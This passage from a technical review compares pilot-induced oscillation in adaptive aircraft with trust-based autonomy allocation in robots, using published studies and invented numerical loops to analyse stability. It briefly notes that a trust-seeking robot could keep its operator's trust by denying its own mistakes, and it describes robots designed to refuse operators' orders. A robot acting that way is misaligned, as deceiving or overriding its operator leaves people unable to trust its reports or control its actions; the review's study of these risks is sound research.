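This has the same form as the delayed loop in the crossover model, with the combined rate of adaptation in place of the crossover frequency. It is stable only if (a + b)·d is less than π/2, or about 1.57. If the delay is 2 seconds and each adapts at a rate of 0.5 per second, either one alone gives a value of 1, and an error shrinks to about 22% of its size over one cycle. Together they give a value of 2, and the error nearly doubles every 7.5 seconds.

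So two ways of adapting that are each stable alone can be unstable together. Slowing the controller to 0.1 per second would lower the value to 1.2 and restore stability, but the controller would then help little in an emergency that lasts only seconds. The example omits important factors, including a pilot's ability to recognise that the controller is adapting and wait for it. It also assumes equal delays, although a controller usually detects an error sooner than a pilot does.

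### Pilot models that adapt

Engineers need a pilot model that also adapts to look for such interactions in simulation. Tohidi and Yildiz built one in *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) by treating the pilot as a model reference adaptive controller. The simulated pilot keeps adjusting until the aircraft follows the reference model, which is the closed loop that the crossover model predicts.

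The crossover frequency comes from earlier experiments on human tracking. It depends on the aircraft and on the highest frequency in the motion the pilot is following. For motion at up to 2 radians per second, the formulas give about 4.6 radians per second if the aircraft integrates the stick movement once and 3.3 if it integrates it twice.

The simulated pilot compensates for its reaction time by predicting where the aircraft will be when its next command takes effect. It bases this prediction on the aircraft's present motion and its own commands from the last τ seconds, which have not yet taken effect. It is not given the aircraft's dynamics, so it learns the weights in the prediction from the error. Tohidi and Yildiz assume that the delay is constant and that both the delay and the dynamics of the pilot's muscles are known. They prove that there is some delay τ* below which the error disappears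 and all signals stay bounded, but the proof does not give a value of τ* that applies to every aircraft.

The model's predictions were compared, both by eye and statistically, with recordings of participants using a joystick and a monitor. The model assumes that the system under the pilot's control is linear and does not adapt, so support from this experiment does not carry over to a pilot flying with an adaptive controller.

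Habboush and Yildiz address that case with a new model and a stability proof. Their simulated pilot knows the healthy aircraft well but not the fault. To the pilot, the adaptive aircraft looks like a linear one whose properties keep changing. The ideal command then depends on both where the aircraft will be and what the controller's parameters will be one reaction time later.

The 2022 model has a weaker guarantee than the 2020 model because the values the pilot has to learn change as the controller adapts. In the 2020 model those values are constant, and the tracking error goes to zero. The 2022 proof shows only that the errors stay bounded and settle into a limited region. Each result holds for delays below some τ*.

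Both models describe an unusually disciplined learner who knows their own reaction time and continuously adjusts in the right direction. The pilots in real PIOs often kept using a strategy that suited the old aircraft, or did not realise they were in an oscillation. A pilot model with a proof of convergence may therefore miss the failures engineers are looking for, as the optimal control model does. It can still be useful in simulation if engineers deliberately go outside the proof's conditions, for example by lengthening the delay. Experiments would need to show whether people adapt this way when the controller is also adapting, particularly after an unexpected failure.

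### Sharing control through spare capacity

Another approach gives the pilot and the adaptive autopilot different jobs, so that they do not both correct the same error. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, address autopilots that disconnect when they can no longer cope, which may return control to the pilot at the worst possible time. They propose that the pilot monitor the capacity for manoeuvre, which is how far the actuators are from their limits. When this falls, the autopilot is running out of control movement, even if the flight path still looks normal.

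In one arrangement, the pilot uses this information to take over before the limit is reached. In another, the autopilot keeps flying and the pilot supervises. After a failure, the pilot gives the autopilot an estimate of the controls' remaining effectiveness and a value, μ, that determines how strongly it should hold back from the limits.

Part of each actuator's range serves as a buffer. Let L be the point where the buffer begins and u the movement the adaptive controller demands. When u is greater than L, the autopilot commands

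(u + μ·L)/(1 + μ)

For an actuator that can move 20° with a buffer starting at 15°, a demand of 25° would normally cause saturation. With μ = 3 the command is 17.5°, and with μ = 9 it is 16°, which leaves 4° in reserve. Reducing the command makes the aircraft follow its intended path less closely. The controller also adjusts its reference model for the missing movement, so that saturation does not cause the update rule to keep changing the parameters.

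In simulations with people at the controls, both arrangements reduced tracking error and left more capacity in reserve. The participants were one airline pilot with 2,600 hours of flight experience and several university students with systematic training. The results are enough to show that people can carry out the roles, but not how well they would do so when surprised. A supervising pilot also needs a reasonable idea of what has failed. Adams would have had to judge this from instruments that the electrical fault had disturbed.

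Eraslan and colleagues also discuss systems in which the automation and the person push on the same control, such as a steering wheel or joystick, and the person can override the automation by pushing harder. In an experiment with one such system, the automation adjusted the strength of its guidance to how tightly the user gripped the control, so it was adapting to the person's behaviour as well as to the machine's.

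## Robots that change their autonomy according to their operator's trust

In trust-based autonomy allocation, a robot estimates how far its operator trusts it and adjusts its autonomy to match. It acts alone more often when it estimates that trust is high, and defers to the operator or asks for help when it estimates that trust is low. Seeing this change in behavior may alter the operator's trust, and so the robot's next estimate. The operator and robot each adjust to the other, as a pilot and an adaptive controller do.

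Designers use trust as one of several signals for sharing control. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) also lists contact force, distance to obstacles, estimated performance and the operator's experience. Some systems switch between manual and autonomous control, while others shift the balance continuously. An early worry was whether people would accept either kind. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) considered automation that changes its own level and can make decisions when time is short. They thought safety required it but did not assume people would accept it, so they analysed how much people said they trusted it.

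### Trust, self-confidence and reliance

Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Experimenters usually measure trust by asking operators to rate it. Self-confidence is the operator's rating of their own ability to do the job by hand. Reliance is behaviour, such as how much of the time the operator leaves the automation on.

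An operator may trust a controller but switch it off because they expect to do better by hand, or distrust it but leave it on because they expect to do worse themselves. A robot that has to infer trust from behaviour may therefore wrongly estimate that trust has fallen when an operator intervenes more often after becoming skilled at manual control.

### The pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray published the classic experiments on this subject in papers in 1992 and 1994. Lee's (1992) dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which Moray supervised, reports four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators decided how much to use the plant's three automatic controllers and how much to control it by hand, and they rated their trust and self-confidence as the experiments went on.

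The first experiment introduced temporary and continuous faults, and the effect of a fault on trust was spread over several trials. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, add that trust depended on current conditions and on recent faults, recent performance and recent levels of trust. In the 1992 paper, trust also did not fully recover when the automation controlling a pump became more reliable.

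In the second experiment, Lee found that trust and self-confidence together tracked the operators' choice between automatic and manual control. A time series model, which predicts each value partly from earlier ones, accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. That is a close fit for human behaviour, but trust and self-confidence do not explain all of it. The model also included individual biases, and according to Gao and Lee, operators' use of automation also depended on their previous use of it, so an operator who tends to leave a controller on is easy to predict without measuring their trust.

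The third experiment gave the same result with different faults. In that experiment, the individual biases also matched the operators' general attitudes to automation, which suggests that the biases reflected something real about the operators.

The fourth experiment, on what information operators used, found that they checked automation more often when they did not trust it. Trust therefore affects what an operator sees, even if the automation stays on and behaves as before. An operator who trusts a controller completely may be slow to notice that it has started to fail.

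### A model of when operators switch

Gao and Lee turned these findings into a model that simulates an operator's decisions step by step. The operator first forms a belief B about how capable the automation is. If C is its actual capability and the operator can see it working, then

B(n) = B(n−1) + [C(n−1) − B(n−1)] / b₁

Here n counts the steps, and b₁ is 1 for a perfectly clear display and larger for a less clear one. If the operator cannot see the automation working, the belief instead drifts back towards its initial value, B(0):

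B(n) = B(n−1) + [B(0) − B(n−1)] / b₀

Trust T follows the belief with a lag:

T(n) = (1 − s)·T(n−1) + s·B(n) + random variation

A small s means that trust changes slowly. Self-confidence follows the same equations, with the operator's manual skill in place of the automation's capability. The operator's preference P for automation is trust minus self-confidence. An operator using the automation switches to manual control when P falls below −θ, and switches back when P rises above +θ. Between these thresholds, the operator stays in the current mode.

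Gao and Lee compared the model with an experiment in which 24 people ran another simulated pasteuriser for 38 four-minute trials over three days. Each trial began in automatic mode. Faults affected the automation in some trials and manual control in others, and they grew larger as the trials progressed. Half of the conditions used sounds that reflected the plant's state, and the other half used meaningless noise. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in the four conditions.

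They had chosen some parameters by searching for a good fit, so these figures do not show how well the model would predict new operators. Their tests of changing one parameter at a time are more informative. The table gives the results for one condition, in which participants heard the useful sounds and faults affected manual control first.

| Version of the model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
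| As fitted (b₁ = 2, s = 0.5, θ = 0.27) | 79% |
| Perfectly clear display (b₁ = 1) | 80% |
| Very unclear display (b₁ = 100) | 35% |
| Trust follows belief without inertia (s = 1) | 77% |
| Trust does not respond to belief (s = 0) | 38% |
| No threshold (θ = 0) | 6% |
| High threshold (θ = 0.7) | 4% |

The threshold matters most. Participants stayed in one mode for nearly all of a trial. Simulated operators kept switching modes during a trial when they had no threshold, and never changed their initial choice when the threshold was high. The case for inertia in trust is weaker here, because removing it worsens the result by only two percentage points. Trust ratings, including those in Lee and Moray's experiments, are better evidence for inertia.

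### Persistence and switching

Across the simulated operators, the probability of using automation rises steeply with preference. Gao and Lee fitted it with the curve

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−5.13·(P + 0.09)))

The operator uses the automation about 11% of the time at a preference of −0.5, 61% at zero and 95% at +0.5. In control terms, the operator's gain is highest near the balance point, so a small change in trust may have a large effect on an operator who is nearly undecided but almost none on one with a strong preference.

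The thresholds also delay each switch. If preference followed a sine wave between −0.5 and +0.5, an operator with a threshold of 0.27 would switch about 33° of phase after trust and self-confidence crossed.

The model predicts very different recoveries depending on whether the operator can see the automation working while controlling by hand. An air traffic controller who is not using a radar can still see its output, for example, whereas people can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter only when somebody uses it.

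If the automation's capability drops from 1 to 0 while manual capability stays at 0.6, the operator switches to manual control on the third step, given the fitted values and no random variation. If the automation then recovers completely and the operator can watch it, they switch back after 5 steps. If they cannot, and b₀ is 50 (a value Gao and Lee found suitable), their belief slowly returns towards its initial value of 1 and they switch back only after 96 steps. An operator whose initial belief was below 0.87 would never switch back.

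Gao and Lee suggest that this difference may explain why trust recovered slowly in the pump experiment but quickly in some others. Their equations also imply a slow cycle if the automation stays broken. An optimistic operator who cannot see it working would return to it after 96 steps, leave again three steps later, and repeat this about every 100 steps, though random variation would make the timing irregular. The cycle comes from a fading memory of failure, so it is not a pilot-induced oscillation in another setting.

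In this model, only the operator decides who is in control. That decision changes what the operator experiences next, but the automation does not respond to the operator's trust.

### What changes when the robot also responds

With trust-based allocation, the robot makes its own decision in each round. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) describes a study by Desai and colleagues in which people could change a remote-controlled car's level of autonomy themselves. They chose a lower level when the car became less reliable, and their average trust was also lower. According to *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021), Desai's group also found that the effect of poor reliability on trust became less apparent over time.

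*Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024) covers the reverse effect, that of autonomy on trust. In this experiment, 24 people guided a remote robot that had either more or less of the control along a path. When the robot had more control, they followed the path more accurately and trusted the robot more, even though they had less control over it. They trusted it less when they struggled to stay on the path.

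When a robot is good at its task, more autonomy improves performance, which raises the operator's trust and leads to still more autonomy, so the loop reinforces itself. When a robot performs badly, more autonomy should expose more of its mistakes and so reduce trust. The same rule for allocating autonomy could therefore amplify a change in trust or oppose it, depending on how good the robot is at the task.

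### A robot that asks for help

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, built and tested a complete loop. A person supervised a simulated robot with an arm as it moved objects from grocery shelves to a bin. On each trial, the robot either tried to collect the object itself or asked the supervisor to do it with a joystick. If the robot tried, the supervisor could let it continue or take over. Obstacles made some objects harder to reach.

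The team scored 3 points if the robot succeeded alone and lost 4 if it failed. It scored 1 if the robot asked for help, and nothing if the supervisor interrupted. Let p be the robot's chance of success and q the chance that the supervisor interrupts. The expected score for an attempt is then

(1 − q)·(7p − 4)

The robot should attempt the task only if this is more than the 1 point for asking. That requires p to be above 5/7, or about 71%, even if the supervisor never interrupts. For a more capable robot, whether to attempt the task depends on the supervisor.

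| Robot's chance of success | Expected score if the supervisor never interrupts | Asking is better if the supervisor interrupts more than |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.25 | 20% of the time |
| 90% | 2.30 | 57% of the time |
| 100% | 3.00 | 67% of the time |

Trust affects the calculation through q. In a first experiment, most participants were more likely to interrupt the robot when their trust was low, particularly on difficult trials. A robot that would almost certainly succeed may therefore do better to ask for help when its supervisor distrusts it, because the supervisor would probably stop it anyway. This calculation covers a single trial, but the actual policy also accounts for how each choice is likely to change trust later.

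The robot could not observe trust directly. It treated trust as either high or low and kept an estimate b of the probability that it was high, which it updated once per trial:

new b = h·b + l·(1 − b)

Here h is the probability that high trust stays high after what has just happened, and l is the probability that low trust becomes high. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the first experiment. If h were 0.95 and l were 0.30 after a success, an estimate of 0.50 would rise to 0.625 after one success and to about 0.71 after two. As in Gao and Lee's model, the estimate moves part of the way towards a new value on each step.

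The probabilities depend on how difficult the trial was, what the robot did, and whether the model counts the result as a good or a bad experience. An interruption counts as bad, like a failed attempt, because the supervisor evidently expected a failure. The update rule therefore changes the estimate in the same way whether the supervisor let the robot try and saw it fail or stopped it beforehand, even though letting it try suggests trust and stopping it suggests distrust.

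When estimated trust is low, the supervisor is more likely to interrupt, so the robot has more reason to ask for help. Asking on a difficult trial counts as a good experience, and the data suggested that it can raise trust. The robot can then start trying difficult objects again. On an easy trial, asking counts as a bad experience because the supervisor expects the robot to manage alone, so a cautious robot could lose trust by asking.

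A supervisor who always stops the robot never finds out whether it would have succeeded, so distrust may persist even if the robot is capable. An operator in Gao and Lee's model faces a similar problem when they cannot see the automation working. Asking for help can help the robot overcome this distrust because it gives the supervisor a different kind of experience with the robot.

In a second experiment, Mangalindan and colleagues found that this policy performed better than the best policy they could compute that ignored trust. The robot's estimates of trust, which used only behaviour, also agreed with the trust that participants reported. This is good evidence that a simple two-level estimate can be useful. But the robot's chance of success on each kind of object was fixed throughout, so the experiment included no sudden changes like those in the aircraft cases, when an operator's habits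 no longer suited the machine.

### Robots that may refuse an order

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, give robots a more contentious kind of autonomy, the ability to refuse orders. One person uses short written commands to direct several robots in a search for earthquake victims. One building has a gas leak that could cause an explosion. Only the robots can detect the gas, but they need the person to treat the injured. When an order conflicts with a robot's own choice of action, the robot can either obey or tell the person which building it is going to instead.

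Li and Zhang define the robot's level of autonomy as 1 − α, where α is the probability that it obeys a conflicting order. The simplest allocation rule sets autonomy in proportion to estimated trust. If the two were equal, a robot with a trust level of 0.8 would obey 20% of conflicting orders, and one with a trust level of 0.3 would obey 70%.

The robots estimate trust only from the commands and when they were sent. The underlying model gives each kind of message a rate:

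rate = λ₀ · exp(θ₁S₁ + θ₂S₂ + ...)

The S terms stand for influences such as trust, the sender's past messages and recent messages from the other side. The θ values measure how strong each influence is. Li and Zhang first estimate these from a period of recorded interaction and a survey of the team. During the mission, the software treats trust as constant within each observation interval and revises its estimate when the interval ends.

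In an invented example, a person sends an average of 0.9 orders per minute when trust is high and 1.64 when it is low, and the robot starts by assigning both states equal probability. If three orders arrive in one minute, the probability that trust is low rises to about 74%. If none arrive, it falls to about 32%. One minute of messages is weak evidence, since the person may have sent three orders because they found three victims. A longer interval would give a steadier estimate, but the robot would be acting on older information.

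Suppose trust is high and the robot refuses an order because it is on its way to the gas leak. The person cannot detect the gas and sees only a robot disobeying an order. Their trust may fall, and they may repeat the order or ask what the robot is doing. At the end of the interval, the robot lowers its estimate of their trust and becomes more obedient. The person may then regain trust, which makes the robot more likely to refuse again. The robot's response tends to reverse the change in trust, but only after a delay. A pilot's corrections have the same basic structure, but a loop like this does not necessarily oscillate.

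The robot's own behaviour also affects its evidence about the operator's trust. After a refusal, an operator may give another order even if their trust has not changed. The model's terms for earlier messages should help to separate the effect of a refusal from a change in trust, but only if people respond to refusals much as they did in the recorded interaction.

A more basic problem with matching autonomy to trust is that, in this scenario, a distrusted robot is more likely to abandon the gas leak when ordered to, even though only the robot can detect the danger. Li and Zhang suggest using a deliberately cautious estimate of trust when safety is critical. This protects the person from an unwelcome refusal, but would make the robot more likely to obey a dangerous order.

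They recognised that simply adjusting autonomy to follow trust could make the team less effective. In their full strategy, the robots therefore also try to build and repair trust, for instance by sharing what they have detected or explaining why their priorities have changed. In a user study, this strategy led to better task performance and greater acceptance by participants than a baseline that did not consider preserving trust. Because the study compared the strategy as a whole, it does not show how much of the improvement came from adjusting autonomy and how much came from giving people an explanation.

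### No measurements of stability

No published experiment appears to measure whether a robot and its operator oscillate when the robot's autonomy follows an estimate of the operator's trust. Research on such loops is recent. The 2021 survey in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* found two studies of trust in which operators chose the control mode, but none in which both the robot and the operator could change it.

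The main results of the two implemented systems concern performance, acceptance and the accuracy of the trust estimate. These are sensible measures of usefulness, but they can hide instability. Suppose a robot acts alone on 10 of 20 trials and asks for help on the rest. The team could get the same score whether the robot switched once, halfway through, or after every trial. Distinguishing these cases would require a record of trust and autonomy over time.

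The newest experiments also have other aims. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) tested three controllers for a self-driving vehicle that merges into traffic beside a human driver. One favours trust, another favours influence over the driver, and the third switches between these aims during the drive. Participants drove with a steering wheel and pedals, then rated their comfort, unease, trust and ability to anticipate the vehicle. The last rating is the most relevant here, because a vehicle that keeps changing its approach should be hard to anticipate. But a single rating cannot show whether the driver and the vehicle were causing changes in each other's behaviour.

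*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) modelled operators' trust but left a robot policy that uses real-time trust estimates for a later experiment. It found that a long explanation was the best way to repair low trust after a failure, while denial was the best way to prevent trust from falling. The second finding shows a risk of using trust as a target, since a robot could keep its operator's trust by denying its own mistakes.

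*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted models to supervisors in a study with 51 participants. It labelled the trust of 59.2% as ambivalent towards the robot's performance, 32.6% as pessimistic and 8.2% as optimistic. These differences matter for stability because the same change in the robot's behaviour could affect one supervisor's trust much more than another's. The researchers next plan a closed loop that would guide trust towards an appropriate equilibrium. A stability test would have to establish whether trust would settle there.

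Some studies report trust that goes up and down. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* cites work that sorted people into "Bayesian decision makers", "disbelievers" and "oscillators" according to how their trust changed over time. The "oscillators" label describes only the pattern of changes, which could come from feedback between the person and the robot, but also from uneven performance or changeable ratings.

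The closest work on allocation may be Lagu's dissertation, *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, whose subtitle includes "stabilization". Its first experiment reallocated tasks according to either performance or heart rate, but not trust. It compared handing over a whole function with handing over part of one, and measured the number of errors.

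## What the cases share and which lessons apply to trust-based allocation

No published work appears to compare pilot-induced oscillation with trust-based autonomy allocation, so no experiment directly supports the comparison made here. The closest discussion is in *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* (2026), where Li, Yu and Lu write that feedback between a truck driver and an automated truck can stabilise or destabilise trust. They do not draw on aviation.

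### The cases side by side

A dash in the table means that the accounts give no clear answer.

| Case | Source of delay | What changed the gain | Trigger | Did withdrawing help? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-15-3, 1967 | Control surfaces at maximum speed | Adaptive gain that rose in thin air | Electrical arcing | Switching the controller off would probably have prevented the limit cycle | — |
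| *Enterprise*, 1977 | Computers, filters and actuators, then rate limits | Stick curve that steepened with deflection; precise landing | Correcting the sink rate above the runway | Yes, in roll | Filter that lowered stick gain; easier landing |
| F-14 backup module | Slow tail surfaces | Pilot inputs that tripled | Looking at the basket instead of the tanker | — | — |
| YF-22, 1992 | Rate-limited tail and nozzles | Steeper stick curve | Raising the gear with the stick forward | Yes in a simulator, but hardly possible at 40 feet | — |
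| C-17, 1993 | Rate-limited ailerons; signal filters | High gain in command and feedback paths | Wing rocking in a crosswind | — | Lower gain; less filtering |
| Gripen, 1993 | Saturated surfaces | Loss of the stabilising loops | Full roll command, then a reversal | Unreliable, because the airframe was unstable | Phase-compensated rate limiters |
| Boeing 777, 1994 | Integrator, then rate limits | Integrator gain set too high | Speedbrakes that made the nose drop | — | Lower integrator gain at touchdown |
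| Airbus A320, 1995 | — | High roll sensitivity at one flap setting | Probably a gust | — | Lower stick sensitivity; full flaps in turbulence |
| Nagoya, 1994 | Not essential | Trim that grew against the pilot | Accidental go-around | No, the aircraft stayed out of trim | Autopilot that disconnects after a firm push |
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | Five-second reset in MCAS | Shorter trim corrections after a handover | Faulty sensor | Cutting electric trim would have stopped the cycle but not restored the trim | Two sensors; one activation; limited trim |

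In most of the oscillations, including the C-17's, delay combined with something that raised the gain. The National Research Council reports that the C-17 pilot was correcting for a crosswind when a wing began to rock. His attempt to stop the rocking started a roll oscillation of about one cycle every two seconds, and the ailerons reached their rate limit. At about 15 feet, the co-pilot began giving opposite commands, and after two cycles the crew steadied the aircraft and broke off the landing. Engineers then lowered the gain around the whole roll loop, removed unnecessary filters to reduce lag, and made less use of the ailerons.

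Engineers also lowered a gain to fix the Shuttle, the 777 and the A320. A gain may be a single number in the software, so it can be easier to change than delay, which is often built into the hardware. Lowering the gain doesn't always help, though. On Lion Air Flight 610, smaller corrections let the nose-down trim accumulate.

Withdrawing helped when the system was stable without the pilot and the pilot had enough height to wait. The T-38 met both conditions in 1960, but the Gripen was not stable without its pilot, and the YF-22 was too low. These are all well-documented cases, so they are not evidence of how often each pattern occurs.

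### From an aircraft to an allocation rule

In trust-based allocation, the robot estimates a deviation in trust and changes its autonomy in response, much as a pilot sees an error in attitude and moves the stick. The operator's trust then responds to the robot's behaviour, as the aircraft responds to the pilot. The human and machine roles are therefore partly reversed, so it is safer to match the elements of the two cases by what they do in the loop.

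| In the aircraft | In trust-based allocation | How well designers can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude error | Difference between estimated trust and its usual level | Indirectly, through behaviour or ratings |
| Pilot gain | Change in autonomy for each point of estimated trust | Exactly, because they choose it |
| Aircraft gain | Change in trust for each step of autonomy | Only by experiment, and it differs between people |
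| Delay | Time needed to estimate trust, plus time for the operator to notice the robot's new behaviour | Partly |
| Rate limit | Limit on how quickly autonomy may change | Exactly |
| Trigger | Robot failure, unfamiliar task or change of software | They can stage many of these in tests |
| Leaving the loop | Holding autonomy at a fixed level | They can choose the level, but must show that it is safe |

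The robot's designers have an advantage in that they can usually choose how strongly it reacts to trust, whereas a pilot close to the ground may have to react strongly. But the stability of the loop also depends on how strongly the operator reacts to the robot, which the designers cannot choose.

### A trust loop with invented numbers

A small numerical example shows how the two reactions combine. All its numbers are invented. Let t(n) be how far trust is from its normal level after interaction n, in points on a 100-point scale, and p(n) how far the operator thinks the robot's performance is from normal. At each interaction, trust moves 30% of the way towards perceived performance:

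t(n+1) = 0.7·t(n) + 0.3·p(n)

The robot adds A units of autonomy for each point by which estimated trust exceeds normal. Suppose that each added unit lowers perceived performance by B points, perhaps because the robot takes on tasks it does badly. If the estimate of trust is d interactions old, then p(n) = −A·B·t(n−d). Writing G for A·B gives

t(n+1) = 0.7·t(n) − 0.3·G·t(n−d)

When d is zero, each interaction multiplies the deviation by 0.7 − 0.3·G. The deviation shrinks toward zero as long as this factor stays above −1, so the loop is stable for G below about 5.7.

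With a delay, trust at the stability limit follows a sine wave of constant size. Let θ be the angle by which the wave advances at each interaction. For d = 2, substituting such a wave into the equation gives

4·cos²θ − 1.4·cosθ − 1 = 0

The relevant solution is cosθ = 0.705, or θ = 45°, so a full cycle takes eight interactions. The gain at the limit is

G = √(1.49 − 1.4·cosθ) / 0.3

which comes to about 2.4. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

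| Age of the trust estimate (interactions) | Largest stable G | Length of a cycle at the limit (interactions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.3 | about 5 |
| 2 | 2.4 | about 8 |
| 4 | 1.7 | about 13 |

Suppose a failure suddenly lowers trust by 10 points and the robot's estimate of trust is two interactions old. With G = 1, trust recovers, rises about 3 points above normal and then settles. With G = 3, the robot keeps its autonomy low after trust has begun to recover, and trust rises to about 12 points above normal by the fifth interaction. The robot then takes on too much, and trust falls to 15 points below normal by the eighth.

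If G is below 1, this loop is stable for any delay, because the weights 0.7 and 0.3·G add up to less than 1 and each new deviation must therefore be smaller than the largest recent one. The loop also stays stable if the delay or the gain varies between interactions, as long as G stays clearly below 1. A designer who keeps G this low does not need to know the delay, but the robot will respond less to real changes in trust.

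### When more autonomy raises trust

The example assumes that added autonomy makes the robot look worse. In the path-following experiment with 24 people, participants trusted the robot more when it had more control. In such a case the feedback is positive. If H is the gain with this opposite sign, then

t(n+1) = 0.7·t(n) + 0.3·H·t(n−d)

With H = 2 and no delay, each deviation grows by 30% per interaction and doubles in fewer than three interactions. A good start can lead to full autonomy, while an early failure can leave the robot hardly acting on its own. This behavior is closer to the divergence at Nagoya than to a pilot-induced oscillation, because trust does not cycle between these extremes.

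Delay has a different effect here, slowing the deviation's growth without stopping it. When the trust estimate is two interactions old, the deviation grows by about 15% per interaction instead of 30%. The loop is stable only if H is below 1, whatever the delay. A faster trust estimator would not fix this instability, so designers would have to lower the gain or set limits on autonomy that do not depend on trust.

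Li, Yu and Lu simulated a loop of this general kind, in which an automated truck follows one driven by a person. The follower keeps a score of how reliable the driver seems and widens the gap when the score falls. The driver trusts the follower less when the gap is far from the size they expect. Li, Yu and Lu also assumed that drivers who trust the follower drive better. When the simulated driving quality dropped for half a second, the gap grew from about 28 to 37 metres and trust fell in both directions before the gap and trust recovered.

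Li and colleagues describe a possible downward spiral, but under their published parameters it cannot last for a driver who expects the average gap of 1.1 seconds. Each trip around the feedback loop reduces a change in the follower's score to at most about a third of its size, so trust always recovers once the disturbance ends. Near the normal state, the feedback is slightly negative, because the follower usually drives a little closer than the driver expects and the driver welcomes a small increase in the gap. Li and colleagues leave lasting states of low trust to future work. No drivers took part in the simulation, and in reality trust may not change within half a second.

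### Trust is slower than an aircraft, and harder to measure

Pilots in an oscillation have seconds to respond, whereas trust may change over minutes. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, the performance measure that worked best for the three groups of supervisors covered the previous 90 or 120 seconds. Trust can also change quickly. *When To Seek Help* (2024) notes that a robot's actions may influence trust within a few interactions, and Li and Zhang write that a violation of trust can interrupt a team's stable periods.

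A slow loop can still be unstable, because stability depends on how the delay compares with the speed of the response. The invented equation counts time in interactions, and its cycle takes eight of them. If interactions were a minute apart, the cycle would last eight minutes, which would give the operator or a monitoring program far more time to intervene than a pilot has. But people may find such a slow cycle harder to recognise. A test of 20 interactions would cover only two and a half cycles, and an operator could easily attribute the changes to good and bad spells in the robot's performance.

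A more serious difference is that an aircraft's sensors measure its attitude directly, whereas a robot has to infer trust from the operator's behaviour or ask for ratings. Changing the robot's autonomy can alter that behaviour without altering trust. For example, a robot might count how often the operator takes over. If greater autonomy leaves fewer opportunities to take over, the count falls, and the robot may infer that trust has risen and take still more autonomy.

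Designers may also want to average noisy estimates over several interactions. In the invented loop, averaging the latest five values makes the estimate two interactions old on average. But averaging also shrinks fast swings, so the loop stays stable up to a G of about 4.9, compared with 2.4 for a plain delay of two interactions. Averaging therefore reduces the original stability margin, but by much less than the plain delay does.

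### Uneven reactions and discrete steps

An aircraft in normal flight responds to equal and opposite stick movements in roughly equal and opposite ways, but people's trust in automation does not respond so evenly to success and failure. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that automation failures changed trust more than successes did. A failure reduced trust more if the final outcome was bad, and a success raised it more if the operator had failed at the task. The gain of a trust loop can therefore depend on the operator's own results as well as the automation's.

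Such unevenness can turn an oscillation into a lasting loss of trust. Suppose trust moves 30% of the way towards perceived performance when it is falling, but only 10% when it is rising. If perceived performance alternates between 10 points above and 10 points below normal, trust settles about 5 points below normal. Average performance has not changed, so measuring it alone would not reveal the cause.

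Feedback can arise in trust-based allocation even though operators are not performing a tracking task. They do not try to hold their trust at a target, and may not think about it at all, but the robot adjusts continually to a measured quantity, and feedback requires only that and some effect on the operator. Tracking is also uncommon in flying, as the National Research Council noted, yet severe oscillations still occur. Because operators are not tracking, high gain in a trust loop would usually come from the allocation rule rather than from the operator's effort.

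Many robots also change autonomy in steps, whereas the invented loop changes it smoothly. Steps limit the size of the swings but can make them harder to remove. Suppose a robot has two levels of autonomy, and the higher level lowers perceived performance by 10 points while the lower level raises it by 10. The robot selects the higher level if trust was above normal two interactions earlier, and otherwise the lower one. If trust again moves 30% of the way at each interaction, it swings about 6 points above and below normal in a cycle of eight interactions and never settles. Halving the effect of each level halves the swings but does not stop them.

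Designers often add a margin to keep a system from switching too readily. If the robot waits to switch until trust has moved 5 points past normal, the cycle lengthens to 12 interactions, but the swings grow to about 8 points. A middle level works better in this example, because small disturbances die away if the robot uses it whenever estimated trust is near normal.

### No counterpart of the crossover model

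Pilots adjust to different aircraft in a predictable way, which the crossover model describes. Engineers can therefore estimate a stability margin for an aircraft before anyone flies it.

No validated model of trust appears to offer such a regularity. The closest measured model is in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*. Participants supervised a simulated group of robots searching for survivors and reported changes in their trust during the task. A model that used only the latest level of trust did about as well as one that also used the level before it. This supports the invented equation's simple form but not its numbers. The robots did not change their autonomy in response to trust, so the study covered only the human half of the loop.

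Participants differed widely. In the fitted models, recent performance had about 8 to 13 times as much immediate effect on trust in the optimistic group as in the ambivalent group. In the pessimistic group, the coefficient had the opposite sign, so better recent performance predicted slightly lower trust. This may be an artefact of the fitting, but a real reversal would turn a loop that opposes changes in trust into one that amplifies them. For some participants, models fitted to one session predicted the next session poorly, which the researchers attribute to differences in how those people responded.

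A designer therefore cannot look up values for a typical operator and calculate a margin from them. Calculations for a trust loop can identify which combinations of gain and delay would be dangerous, but designers need experiments to find out whether real operators come close to those combinations.

### Lessons that hold for any delayed feedback loop

Some lessons from the aircraft cases depend only on the mathematics of feedback. One is that gain and delay have to be judged together. A robot that responds strongly to trust may work well with a fresh estimate of it but become unstable when the estimate is older. Similarly, *Enterprise* became prone to oscillation when the need to land precisely raised the pilot's gain. Checking the trust estimator and the allocation rule separately would not reveal this instability.

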